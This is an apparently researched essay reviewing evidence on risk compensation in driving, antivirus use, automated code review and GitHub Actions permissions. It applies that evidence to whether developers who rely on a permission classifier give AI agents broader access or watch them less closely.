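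Experiments suggest that some people change how they drive when they wear a seat belt, but only slightly. Janssen had drivers in the Netherlands who didn't normally wear belts put them on for a 105-kilometre motorway route, and they drove faster, by about 1% according to Evans.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels turning under hard braking, so the driver can still steer and usually stops sooner on a slippery road. They do very well on test tracks. One German researcher predicted that fitting them to every car in the country would reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

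Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm tested this with taxis in Munich. They randomly assigned drivers to otherwise identical cabs with and without anti-lock brakes, so reckless drivers could not have chosen the better brakes. The cabs with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others.

The researchers also observed that drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, took curves more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and more often forced someone to act quickly to avoid a collision. A later analysis of a year's accidents at the same company again found no overall difference, but the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

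The offset was about complete when measured by the number of crashes, but smaller when measured by harm, because the crashes that the brakes prevented were more severe than the ones they seemed to cause. Evans therefore classed the Munich result as a partial offset.

American crash records are more ambiguous. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998), Evans studied seven General Motors models that came without anti-lock brakes in 1991 and with them as standard in 1992. Buyers of a given model year could not choose whether to get the brakes, which limits the bias from reckless drivers choosing them. Evans used crash reports from five states and corrected for the 1992 cars being newer.

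On wet roads in Texas, cars without anti-lock brakes ran into the vehicle ahead 151 times and were hit from behind 108 times. For cars with them, the counts were 44 and 75. This lower ratio could mean that cars with anti-lock brakes hit others less, or that they were hit more. To separate the two effects, Evans used side impacts as a rough measure of how many cars of each type were on the road, assuming that anti-lock brakes have little effect on the chance of being hit from the side. Across the five states, anti-lock brakes reduced the risk of running into the car ahead on wet roads by 32% (standard error 8 percentage points) and raised the risk of being struck from behind by 30% (standard error 14 percentage points).

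The increase in rear strikes could have happened without any change in behaviour, because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room, and that driver may have ordinary brakes. The case for compensation rests more on two other results. Evans found that cars with anti-lock brakes had a 39% higher risk of rolling over, relative to other crashes, and thought slightly higher speeds probably contributed. However, a car that can still steer might also leave the road and roll where a car without anti-lock brakes would have skidded into a tree. In Oregon, owners of cars with anti-lock brakes had 18% more speeding convictions relative to other offences, but this comparison did not adjust for the age of the cars.

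*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo, 1997) studied taxis driving between Oslo and its airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without. The study also looked at airbags, which protect people in a crash but don't prevent one, and found that drivers compensated more for the brakes than for the airbags.

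NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, found no evidence that drivers compensate for anti-lock brakes by driving less carefully. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent instrumented cars to 12 people for two months each. The anti-lock function worked for one month, and for the other the team disabled it by removing its fuse and hid the dashboard light. Drivers' speed, acceleration, following distance, steering and lane changes did not differ significantly between the two months. The sample was small, and all the drivers had long commutes, mostly on fast roads, where they would seldom brake hard enough to notice the system. However, the same measurements were sensitive enough to pick up differences between younger and older drivers.

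A larger roadside study in Ohio also found no significant effect, although cars with anti-lock brakes went slightly faster on average at each site. Drivers' limited knowledge of the brakes may explain this. In a telephone survey, many didn't know what anti-lock brakes did, and 18% didn't know whether their own car had them. Mazzae and colleagues point out that people could hardly adapt to something they knew so little about. By contrast, people who drove faster with anti-lock brakes in a test-track experiment had first heard an explanation of the benefits and practised emergency stops. Munich's taxi drivers also had more chance to learn about the brakes, because they drove the cars all day for work.

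Early American data had also shown more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road, which many people took as a sign of compensation. By 2000 most of that increase had disappeared. Among fatal crashes, only rollovers of light trucks and vans still showed a significant increase.

### When the car takes over part of the driving

A driver with better brakes still decides when to brake. Adaptive cruise control automates some of those decisions by slowing the car to keep a set distance behind the vehicle ahead. The driver still has to watch the road and take over when the system can't handle a situation.

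In a simulator study that Vrolix reports, people using adaptive cruise control drove faster, left shorter minimum gaps and braked harder in an emergency. Rudin-Brown and Parker asked 18 drivers on a test track to press the brake whenever they saw the lead car's brake lights come on. With adaptive cruise control running, the drivers responded within a safe time about a third less often and kept to their lane less well.

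The worst results came when adaptive cruise control reached its limits. Systems at the time could not detect stationary objects, so one simulator study had drivers approach a queue of stopped traffic. Drivers using the system reacted too late and hit the queue more often than drivers without it, even though the researcher had told them about its limits. In another study, the system failed without stopping the car, and four of 12 drivers hit the vehicle ahead.

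Partial automation also steers, but the driver is still supposed to supervise. Studies by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, found that drivers became more distracted when using it. The samples were small, with 29 drivers in Volvos and 14 in Teslas. The Insurance Institute has also found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Distraction is one possible reason, but the systems may also do little in the situations where people crash.

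### Why brakes differ from belts

Anti-lock brakes and adaptive cruise control change what it is like to drive. Better brakes reward riskier driving straight away, because drivers can go faster and find that nothing bad happens. Seat belts don't have this effect, since they don't help a driver who takes a wet bend too fast stay on the road. Adaptive cruise control adds another reward by letting drivers turn some of their attention to something else.

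By 1991, Evans already expected drivers to respond to changes they could readily feel, such as better braking, handling or headlights. In one of his experiments, drivers waiting at a junction judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. A more powerful engine could have given them an extra half second of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three-quarters of it.

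Airbags don't fit this explanation well. Drivers can't feel an airbag until it inflates, yet Peterson and colleagues found that injury claims rose relative to other cars after manufacturers added airbags, though in only two of the four yearly comparisons. They also found that drivers of cars with airbags started an unusually large share of fatal crashes in Virginia in 1993. Advertising may have made drivers aware enough of airbags to respond to them, or aggressive drivers may have bought those cars first. The Oslo study makes it seem less likely that drivers in general respond strongly to airbags.

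Painted pedestrian crossings are an exception. Herms compared 400 marked crossings with 400 unmarked ones over five years and found that, relative to the number of people crossing, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians at the marked ones. Paint doesn't physically protect pedestrians or have any effect they can feel. But it could lead them to watch less carefully because they expect drivers to watch for them, although in Evans's interpretation drivers had not become any more careful. If so, people can leave a task to others just because something suggests that the others are doing it.

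The NHTSA results may be less of an exception than they seem, because many drivers hadn't noticed their anti-lock brakes. Under Hedlund's conditions, people don't compensate for a safeguard they haven't noticed.

### From drivers to developers

A permission classifier that replaces approval prompts is more like adaptive cruise control than a seat belt, because it takes over the job of checking each action. The traffic evidence suggests that developers will pay less attention to what their agents do, and that warning them about the classifier's limits won't be enough to prevent this. Drivers who knew that their cruise control couldn't detect stopped cars still relied on it to stop.

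The comparison with driving speed gives weaker support for the prediction that developers will grant broader permissions. Drivers with adaptive cruise control did choose riskier settings, such as higher speeds and shorter gaps, but these take almost no effort to change and bring an immediate benefit. Replacing a narrow credential that already works takes more effort and has no immediate benefit.

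Drivers also adjust their speed at every bend. Even a driver who is overconfident about anti-lock brakes will usually slow down on sheet ice, and drivers become somewhat more cautious after a skid or a near miss. A credential stays as broad as it was when the developer issued it, whatever the agent is doing now. An agent with too much access can work perfectly for months, so its developer may never experience the equivalent of a near miss. Compensation could therefore be rarer among developers than among drivers, but last much longer when it happens.

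The biggest difference between drivers and developers is who gets hurt. Drivers risk their own bodies, which limits how much safety most of them will trade for speed, while a developer who gives an agent administrator access often risks other people's data. Developers may therefore take more risk than drivers in a comparable position. Whether a new safeguard would change developers' behaviour more than drivers' depends on how many developers were holding back out of concern for customers, which we can't learn from traffic studies.

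Pedestrians are the closest counterpart to those customers, since they are harmed by careless driving they didn't choose. The belt studies are somewhat reassuring about them, and the evidence on anti-lock brakes is more reassuring. Farmer and colleagues found that cars with these brakes were involved in fewer crashes that killed people outside the car, although deaths among their own occupants rose. A platform's classifier can also protect outsiders, by blocking an action that would have leaked their data. Traffic has no counterpart to attackers, however, because nobody on the road searches for drivers who have become careless.

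Researchers could also use the belt studies' methods to measure compensation among developers. A platform that introduced a classifier to different customers at different times could compare how their agents' permissions changed, much as Cohen and Einav compared states. Simply comparing customers who use a classifier with those who don't would risk repeating the mistake Cohen and Einav found in the earlier work. Companies whose agents already have dangerous levels of access have the most reason to switch a classifier on, so the classifier would appear to cause the broad permissions that led them to adopt it.

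## Do people take more risks when security software protects them?

Antivirus software resembles a platform's classifier more closely than any car safety feature does. One company builds it for millions of customers, it stops some attacks but misses others, and users still decide what to install and which websites to visit. Attackers look for careless users, as they do for careless developers. Several studies have found more viruses or security incidents among people who use antivirus software, but none has shown that the software made them careless.

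### More antivirus, more viruses

In September 2010, for the study *It's All About The Benjamins*, Christin, Egelman and colleagues used Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs to offer people money to download an unknown program and run it for an hour. The program was harmless, but participants had no way to know that. The team raised the payment each week, from 1 cent to $1. Of the people who viewed the task, 22% ran the program at 1 cent and 43% did at $1.

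The program sent back a list of everything else running on each of the 965 computers. Of the 766 with security software, 17.6% had malware, compared with 11.6% of the 199 without security software. Christin and colleagues suggest that people may behave riskily because they "blindly trust the software to fully protect them", and cite Peltzman's theory of risk compensation.

This result is fragile, because one more infected computer in the unprotected group would have made it statistically insignificant by the usual threshold. The team identified software only by name and thought that some of the apparent security software was probably malware in disguise, so it may have counted some infected computers as protected. It also had data only from people who had run the program, so it couldn't tell whether antivirus users were more willing to run it, which would have been a more direct test of compensation.

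Misplaced trust was clearer on online forums, where workers rated the task as legitimate partly because their antivirus software hadn't flagged the program. Such software generally looks for known malware, so the lack of a warning was little evidence that a brand-new program was safe.

Pearman, Munson and colleagues (2016) set out to test compensation directly in *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior*. They monitored more than 200 Windows users for over a year and surveyed 249 people, including 114 of those they monitored. Antivirus users were more likely to have turned off operating system updates and more likely to say they delayed or declined software updates, but neither difference was statistically significant. Antivirus users were significantly more likely to have had viruses in the past. The researchers called their data preliminary and wanted larger samples.

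Pearman and colleagues thought some survey answers seemed to imply compensation. One person considered antivirus software necessary because working online meant visiting many websites they didn't fully trust. Another liked "to poke around on the Internet" and needed something to clean up afterwards. The answers don't show whether these people would have avoided such websites without antivirus software. If so, they were compensating; otherwise, they were taking a sensible precaution against a risk they already ran.

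In a survey of 1,072 people reported in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software* (Jardine, 2020), users of commercial antivirus software were more likely than non-users to report a security incident in the past year. This remained true after statistical corrections for two other possible explanations, that victims buy protection and that people differ in what they know about incidents. Non-users who considered risky email habits more dangerous reported somewhat fewer incidents, but antivirus users showed no such pattern. Perhaps worry makes people careful only when they have no software to rely on.

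The gap in reported incidents shrank by about 7 percentage points for each year people had used the software. After five years, users and non-users were statistically indistinguishable. Jardine explains this with a revised version of risk homeostasis, in which new security technology can do harm at first but makes little or no difference in the long run.

### Why antivirus users can look reckless

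The same pattern could appear without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose many people buy antivirus software just after an attack. Those who bought it last month will report that attack when asked about the past year, but those who bought it five years ago won't. New users would then report the most attacks, and the gap would shrink with each year of use. Jardine's correction for victims buying protection may deal with this, but only if it separates people attacked before they bought the software from those attacked afterwards. Pearman and colleagues' finding is even more vulnerable, because a virus "in the past" may be the reason someone installed the software.

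People who take more risks have more reason to buy protection. Someone who downloads pirated films every night may have antivirus software and still get more viruses than someone who has no such software but only reads the news.

Antivirus users are also more likely to find out that something has gone wrong. Suppose 20% of computers in each group become infected each year. If antivirus users discover 80% of their infections and other people discover half, 16% of antivirus users will report an infection, compared with 10% of the others. One half is a realistic figure. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) describes a field study in Montreal that collected 15 user reports about computers with threats the antivirus software had missed. Seven of the reports mentioned nothing strange.

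Other comparisons point the opposite way. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues cite a 2009 report on 107,435 people who scanned their computers with one company's product. It found infections on 32% of protected machines and 46% of unprotected ones. That sample is also biased, because people often run such a scan when they already suspect an infection. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues also cite a 2011 study of home internet traffic, in which Maier and colleagues found little relationship between risky behaviour and keeping antivirus software and operating systems up to date. This is some evidence against compensation, but cautious people may be more likely to install updates, which could hide a tendency for protected people to take more risks.

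The Montreal study could not measure compensation, because all 50 participants had the same laptop and antivirus software for four months. But its results help estimate how much extra exposure would cancel the software's benefit. The software blocked 95 of the 115 threats the team found, or 83%, although it scored 98% or 99% in laboratory tests during the same period. At 98%, exposure would have to grow fiftyfold, but at 83%, about sixfold would be enough. Twelve of the missed programs were unwanted rather than clearly malicious. Excluding them raises the catch rate to 92% and the break-even multiple to about 13, still far below what the laboratory results imply. A developer who relied on a vendor's test results for an agent safeguard could similarly overestimate how much extra exposure it can offset.

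People's habits mattered a great deal even when they had identical protection. Of the 14 participants who used file-sharing networks, 12 faced at least one attack, blocked or successful, compared with 11 of the other 36. So did seven of the nine participants with high computer expertise, compared with 16 of the other 41. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues suggest that experts may be overconfident, enjoy risk or use their computers more. The groups are small, but the results give little reason to expect technical knowledge alone to keep developers careful.

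A similar trial could test for risk compensation without leaving anyone unprotected. Every participant would receive the same antivirus software, but the researchers would randomly choose half to see regular messages about what it had blocked. If those people took more risks than the others, their awareness of the protection would be the likely cause. A platform could run the same test with a permission classifier by varying how much of the classifier's activity each developer sees.

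### When a tool checks the code

Researchers can get closer to establishing causation in studies of programmers, because they can give a tool to some and withhold it from others. But the results need careful interpretation when the tool is an AI assistant that writes code, because such an assistant is not a safeguard. A developer who trusts its code too much is relying too heavily on automation, and may have no added protection to compensate for. An automated code reviewer is a much better comparison with a platform's classifier, because it is designed to catch mistakes.

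In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review small programs containing planted problems, sometimes alone and sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average, but the developers' final reviews identified a median of 50% whether or not they started from one.

If the developers had searched as thoroughly as before and still found half of the problems that ChatGPT missed, they and ChatGPT together would have found about 71%. The share missed would have fallen from 50% to 29%. It actually stayed at 50%, so the offset ratio is 1. This rough calculation mixes averages and medians, and it overstates the lost benefit if ChatGPT mostly found problems that people would have found anyway. Even so, the study is the clearest evidence here that an automated check can lead people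 to check less thoroughly themselves.

With ChatGPT's help, the developers focused on the lines it had mentioned and paid less attention to the rest of the program, though they spent no less time on the reviews and were no more confident in the result. A developer could therefore do less of their own checking without feeling any safer, which the usual account of risk compensation would not cover. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of automated review at a company, one respondent feared a more deliberate kind of neglect, in which reviewers would assume that if there were another problem, "the bot would have written it".

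The experiment tested general quality problems and used a model that is now old. A better reviewer would change the result. When the researchers supplied a review containing every planted problem and presented it as automated, developers usually kept all of the problems and so missed none. The danger arises when a tool directs people's attention but misses problems they would have to find themselves.

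### When a tool writes the code

Two experiments from 2026 found no clear loss of security when developers used coding assistants. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) assigned 159 freelance developers to build part of a website with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Among those who submitted working code, the average security scores out of 5 were 1.81 with no AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version. The differences were not statistically significant.

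These scores depend on both the quality of the assistant's suggestions and the care of the person using them. Insecure password storage fell from 40% of submissions without AI to about 19% with it, but roughly 95% in both cases had a flaw that lets a malicious website send requests in a logged-in user's name. The developers could have checked the code less and still done slightly better because Gemini's suggestions stored passwords securely. Jost and colleagues saw only the finished code, so they couldn't separate the effect of the suggestions from the effect of the developers' care.

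In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had each of 44 professionals complete one security task with GitHub's Copilot assistant and another without it. None of the resulting programs was fully secure, although participants knew that the researchers would assess security. Only two participants deliberately mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot. Participants recognized that their work was insecure in eight cases without Copilot and three with it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

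When the researchers later asked Copilot to improve the code using security best practices, it fixed 13 of 14 cases in which the program could have used an outdated form of encryption, though it left most flaws in the other task untouched. The developers could easily have asked for this themselves but seldom did. However, they made nearly all the same mistakes without Copilot, so the study doesn't show that the assistant made them less careful. An older experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Mousavi and colleagues mention, did find that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and had more misplaced confidence in it, but it used a much earlier model.

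In interviews, some developers say they have become less careful. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 software engineers and watched 14 of them code with Gemini. None mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two caught security problems that the task hadn't pointed out. One engineer said, "I become lazy with AI tools". According to Bappy and colleagues, these tools lead engineers to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it, and time pressure can then get in the way. The study had no comparison group, so the engineers might have overlooked the same problems when writing code themselves. Some participants had responded to the new risks by restricting their agents' permissions, without any guidance to do so.

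Developers can also be suspicious of AI. In an experiment with 125 participants, mostly master's students, *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) found that people turned away from a security fix when they learned that an AI had written it, regardless of its technical merit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that only 7% reviewed code changes with a lot of AI-written code about the same way as other changes. More than half looked harder for changes that were unnecessarily large or complex, and 53% said they restricted what their agents could access. But 69% agreed that reading line by line couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce, so a developer who distrusts the assistant may still have to rely on an automated check.

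### Taking the hazard away

Google's work on web security shows what can happen when programmers no longer have to be vigilant. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets their own code to run in another person's browser. They might type it into a name field on a website that inserts names into its pages without making them safe first. To prevent this, programmers have to handle such text correctly every time. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (2021), a paper from Google, argues that decades of inspection and testing have failed to guarantee that complex websites are free of the flaw.

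Google instead replaced the risky functions with safe ones. If a programmer tries to put untrusted text into a page in a dangerous way, the program won't build until they use a safe method. Google says about a dozen full-time security engineers can oversee more than 10,000 developers this way, by maintaining the core libraries and reviewing the few pieces of code that need special treatment. It says this has reduced the remaining flaws to nearly zero. PortSwigger's *Google checks rise of DOM XSS with Trusted Types* describes a related protection in the browser itself, which Google had used since 2019. Google had seen no cases of one common form of cross-site scripting in the applications it had moved to this protection.

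Google's adoption of the programming language Rust in Android follows the same idea. Older languages such as C and C++ let programmers accidentally read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory, which attackers can often exploit. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could do this, although programmers can mark exceptions. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reports that memory-safety flaws had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. He estimates that Rust code has a thousandth as many of these flaws per line as Android's C and C++ code (The Hacker News, 2025).

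Google reported these figures about its own products, and it didn't choose at random which parts of Android to write in Rust. Different programmers or easier tasks could explain part of the thousandfold difference, but could hardly explain all of it.

The Android figures also allow a rough check for compensation. If Rust made programmers careless about what the compiler doesn't check, they should make more of the mistakes it can't catch. But Google reversed changes written in Rust only about a quarter as often as other changes, even though reviewers spent 25% less time on them. The compiler may well have crowded out some of the reviewers' effort, but there is no sign that this did any harm.

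### Why removal leaves less room for carelessness

If programmers who trust a scanner write twice as many dangerous flaws and the scanner catches the same share, twice as many get through. A library that makes the flaw impossible to write keeps the number at zero no matter how careless programmers become, because unsafe code produces an error message instead of a vulnerable website. Google's results are close to this ideal, apart from mistakes in the libraries and in the exceptions that security engineers approve.

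The error message also gives programmers a reason to write safe code. When a scanner finds nothing, the programmer can carry on and easily mistake the lack of warnings for proof of safety, as the workers on Amazon's marketplace did with their antivirus software. With a safe library, the programmer has to fix a dangerous shortcut immediately or ask for an exception, and asking usually takes more effort than writing the code safely. A company can also count and review exceptions much more easily than it can notice that its programmers have stopped paying attention.

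Even when a safeguard removes one hazard, people may compensate by taking less care over others. A library for displaying text safely can prevent cross-site scripting on a billing website, but it doesn't check who may see which invoice. A programmer who takes the library as proof that the website is secure could neglect that check, and a customer could then see somebody else's invoice.

Google's libraries are also centralized safeguards. A small team builds them, and thousands of developers rely on them without much thought. Their success suggests that people can safely rely on a shared safeguard unless it still requires them to be careful while giving them less reason to be.

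A permission classifier detects an agent's dangerous actions, while a key that can only read one customer's invoices makes many of them impossible. The developer can still offset this protection by switching to a broader key, but a company can require someone else to approve that specific change.

Platforms can't copy Google's method directly, however. Google could ban risky ways of inserting text into web pages on all its sites because programmers had a safe alternative. Some agents need to issue refunds, so a platform can't take that permission away from all of them. Someone who knows each agent's job has to decide which permissions it needs, and that is often the same developer who may have become less careful because of the classifier.

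## What do software supply chains show?

Most software includes code that its developers didn't write. The developers of an online shop may install packages written by hundreds of strangers, test each change on GitHub's servers and run the site on a hosting company's machines. These outside suppliers make up the shop's software supply chain. A few of them can check code or block attacks for millions of developers.

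Many of those developers now build agents too, and researchers can often count their permission settings because the files are public. These counts show a great deal of excess access but little sign that shared safeguards caused it. Developers mostly keep the permissions the platform gave them.

### The token in every build

GitHub Actions is a service on the code-hosting site GitHub that automates routine work such as testing a program or publishing a new version. Developers describe the work in a file called a workflow, which contains one or more jobs, each made up of a series of steps. Many steps run plug-ins written by other people. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) reports that 99.7% of 213,854 projects ran at least one outside plug-in.

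When a job starts, GitHub gives it an access token, a key to the project that expires when the job ends. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) lists 16 areas that the token can open for reading or writing, including the code, published packages and security alerts. Testing a program usually requires only reading its code. If the token also allows writing, a malicious plug-in can add a back door to the program, much as a compromised billing agent could issue refunds with an administrator's key.

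### Almost everyone kept the default

Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8% of GitHub workflows had excess privileges, counting a workflow as over-privileged if it could write to the project's code. At the time, GitHub gave every workflow write access unless the developer changed the setting. Only about 900 of the 447,238 workflows, or 0.2%, contained any permission setting, so the 99.8% consists almost entirely of workflows whose developers kept the default.

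Developers had little time to change the default, because GitHub (2021) introduced the setting in April 2021 and the study drew its projects from activity up to that July. The study also included only projects in which an automated build had left some trace, so an unusually large share may have needed write access. The figure is therefore a poor measure of developers' carelessness, though it describes GitHub's default well.

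Palo Alto Networks' *Third-Party GitHub Actions* (2023) is fairer to developers because it compares the access that builds received with what their plug-ins needed. The security company examined build logs from 2,000 of the most popular projects and found that 80% set no permissions in their workflow files, and 86% of those gave plug-ins too much access. Of the projects that set permissions, 36% still gave too much.

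Those more careful developers had a hard job because there is no central list of the access each plug-in needs. Palo Alto Networks had to write its own software to work this out from the plug-ins' code. About half of the 1,000 popular plug-ins it analysed never read or changed the project, so they needed no access.

Developers also tend to keep narrow defaults. If a stranger proposes a change from their own copy of a public project, GitHub normally runs the build with a read-only token and without the project's stored passwords and keys. Developers can avoid these limits by using a different, more permissive trigger for the build. In the data from Koishybayev and colleagues, 44.4% of projects used the ordinary trigger and only 3.5% used the permissive one. The permissive trigger suits fewer tasks, which explains part of the gap, but most developers evidently didn't seek broader access when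 GitHub withheld it.

### After GitHub narrowed the default

In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made read-only tokens the default for new organizations and for new projects in personal accounts. Existing organizations and projects kept their settings, and anyone could switch back to write access. A new project in an organization inherits that organization's setting, so a project created today in an older organization can still start with write access. A developer who has heard that new projects get read-only tokens could easily assume that this one does too.

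GitHub later acknowledged that many workflows still had full write access they didn't need because of old default settings. It released a tool that monitors a workflow run and recommends the minimum permissions. New work had a better default by then, but developers still had to update old workflows themselves.

Some existing workflows did gain permission settings. *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Huang and Lin) compares the same 18,938 workflows in December 2022 and September 2024. All came from popular projects founded before 2023, so none had been created under the new default. The share with no permission setting fell from 84.7% to 74.9%. At that pace, it would take about 13 more years for all of them to have one.

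That study also allows a rough check on whether developers who took more care over tokens became less careful about other things, and it shows no clear change in either direction. The number of places where workflows risked exposing passwords or keys rose from 2,345 to 2,617, but the change was not statistically significant. Slightly fewer workflows used plug-ins from unverified creators without locking them to an exact version.

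A missing permission setting has also become harder to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) found no permission setting in about 71% of the workflows it sampled from Java, Python and C++ projects. These workflows can write to the code under the old default but not under the new one. Under the new default, the developer loses nothing by leaving the setting out, which would be a harmless form of crowding out.

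Under risk compensation, developers would respond to a new protection by switching their tokens back to write access. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) suggests that this is uncommon. Developers seldom changed permissions after creating a workflow, and when they did, they mostly added finer limits. The arrival of AI coding tools made no clear difference to how often they edited workflows. However, edit histories can't show whether developers chose broad access at the start because another safeguard seemed good enough.

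The GitHub evidence shows that permissions were too broad, but it fails the three-part test on cause. Write access was the default from the beginning, so developers did not adopt it in response to a safeguard. There is also no safeguard benefit to use in calculating an offset ratio. The evidence fits much better with developers leaving a bad default unchanged out of inertia.

If agent developers behave the same way, a platform's default permissions will matter more than whether it runs a classifier.

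### When the platform offers no narrower key

GitHub applies permissions to a whole job, so even a careful developer may be unable to give each plug-in only the access it needs. If one step in a job lists the files that have changed and the next posts comments on them, both get write access, though only the second needs it. Moazen and colleagues, using workflows from October 2026, estimated that 46.3% of 12,915 jobs gave at least one step access that only another step needed. Among jobs with several steps whose needs they could determine, the figure was 97%.

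The drop from 99.8% to 46.3% is not evidence of progress, because the two studies define excess access differently. The newer definition is also strict, since it counts even unused permission to read data that was already public. When Moazen and colleagues ran 39 of the affected jobs, 38 had steps with unused access, but only 14 did when they excluded that permission.

GitHub sets permissions for a whole job, so every step in the job gets the same access, whether or not it needs it. In the most popular over-privileged jobs that researchers tested, around six steps had write access and only one needed it. Developers can avoid this by splitting a job into several, but separate jobs don't share files, so the workflow becomes harder to write and maintain. The researchers instead built a system that gives each step its own limited access, which slowed steps by about 8% on average. In a survey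 of developers' habits, the excess access would look like poor security practice, although much of it comes from how GitHub designed its permissions.

GitHub can also fix such problems without waiting for developers. Builds often save files in a shared cache so that later builds run faster. Until 2026, an outsider who influenced one build could leave a malicious file there, and a trusted build might later load it. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a change that prevents builds from writing to the main cache if outsiders can start them. The change applies regardless of how careful a developer is.

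### Plug-ins that nobody had reviewed

In March 2025, attackers took over tj-actions/changed-files, a popular plug-in that lists which files have changed. They redirected its existing version labels to malicious code, so projects that relied on those labels began running it. The code searched the build machine's memory for passwords and keys and printed them in the build logs. Moazen and colleagues cite an estimate that the attack affected 23,000 projects.

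GitHub had long advised developers to refer to plug-ins by a fingerprint of the exact code, which an attacker can't redirect in this way. Koishybayev and colleagues had found that fewer than 2% of projects followed the advice.

A read-only token would have limited what the attackers could do to a project's code, but it would not have protected the other keys in memory. Some of those keys were tokens for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Anyone with a developer's npm token may be able to publish a malicious update under that developer's name, so the harm can spread to people who have never used the plug-in.

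In a 2026 attack, compromised npm packages took the GitHub token from builds that ran them. Moazen and colleagues report that the packages used the token's write access to save stolen secrets in the victims' own projects. A read-only token would have prevented the attackers from getting the secrets out this way, but not from reading them.

Such attacks are hard to blame on developers trusting the platform to check the code, because platforms did little checking. Koishybayev and colleagues compared GitHub with rival build services and found that no service that allowed outside plug-ins reviewed them for quality. To publish a plug-in in GitHub's marketplace, a developer only had to turn on two-factor authentication. GitHub gave some creators a "verified" badge, but the badge applied to the creator and did not mean that GitHub had checked each new version of the code. 97% of projects used at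 least one plug-in from a creator without the badge.

Developers can't compensate for a review that doesn't exist, but they might wrongly believe that someone has reviewed a plug-in. That would be confusion about who is responsible for reviewing it. The workflow files can't show whether developers believe this, because a busy developer may install a plug-in knowing that nobody has reviewed it. A registry that scans its contents, as OpenClaw's does, would be a better place to look for compensation. Researchers could check whether users give an agent more access when its skills have a benign verdict than when the verdict is pending.

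### Filtering attacks on React

The closest counterpart to an agent platform's classifier is a web application firewall. It checks visitors' requests before they reach a website and blocks those that look like attacks. In December 2025, several hosting companies used these firewalls to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites.

The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, had the highest severity score, 10. An attacker could run their own code on a vulnerable server without logging in, by sending it one specially written request. According to React (2025), a researcher reported the flaw on 29 November, and React's developers published the fix and disclosed the flaw on 3 December. In between, they worked with hosting companies to prepare filters.

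Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, switched on its filter a day before the disclosure. The filter covered free and paying customers whose traffic passed through the firewall (Cloudflare, 2025). The hosting company Vercel also had filters running before the disclosure. Godinho reports in *CVE-2025-55182* that the security company Bitsight saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw on 5 December, soon after the disclosure.

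All three organizations still told customers to update at once and did not present the filters as a substitute. React warned customers not to depend on the filters. Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025) called updating the only complete fix. Vercel also disclosed that it had already found and closed ways around its own rules, and it offered $50,000 for each new critical bypass.

### Did customers put off the update?

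The filters met Hedlund's conditions for customers to compensate by delaying updates. The companies announced the filters publicly, the filters reduced the immediate danger, and updating a working website takes time and can break things. With the filters in place, a team that would otherwise have worked through the night on the update might reasonably have waited until Monday.

Many sites remained vulnerable. CyberScoop quotes an estimate by the security company Wiz that half of the exposed systems were still unpatched while attacks were spreading quickly. ThaiCERT's *React2Shell vulnerability crisis escalates* (12 December 2025) cites figures from the monitoring group Shadowserver showing that more than 644,000 web domains were potentially at risk and over half had yet to update. Kelly Shortridge, an executive at Fastly, which also sells such filters, was surprised that some security teams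 weren't taking the flaw seriously.

But slow updating is normal. Rapid7 (2021) found that 29% of affected Microsoft Exchange email servers had no protection against a well-known group of flaws months after fixes were available, and another 3% were only partly patched. SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, looked at several older flaws and found that the number of vulnerable systems usually falls slowly and fairly steadily. So the fact that half of React sites were unpatched after nine days doesn't suggest an unusual delay.

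The December counts don't separate sites behind a filter from other sites, so they can't show whether the filter made anyone slower. They may not even count filtered sites reliably, since a filter could block a researcher's test request along with real attacks. The episode therefore fails the causal part of the test, because it doesn't establish that the filter led customers to take fewer precautions.

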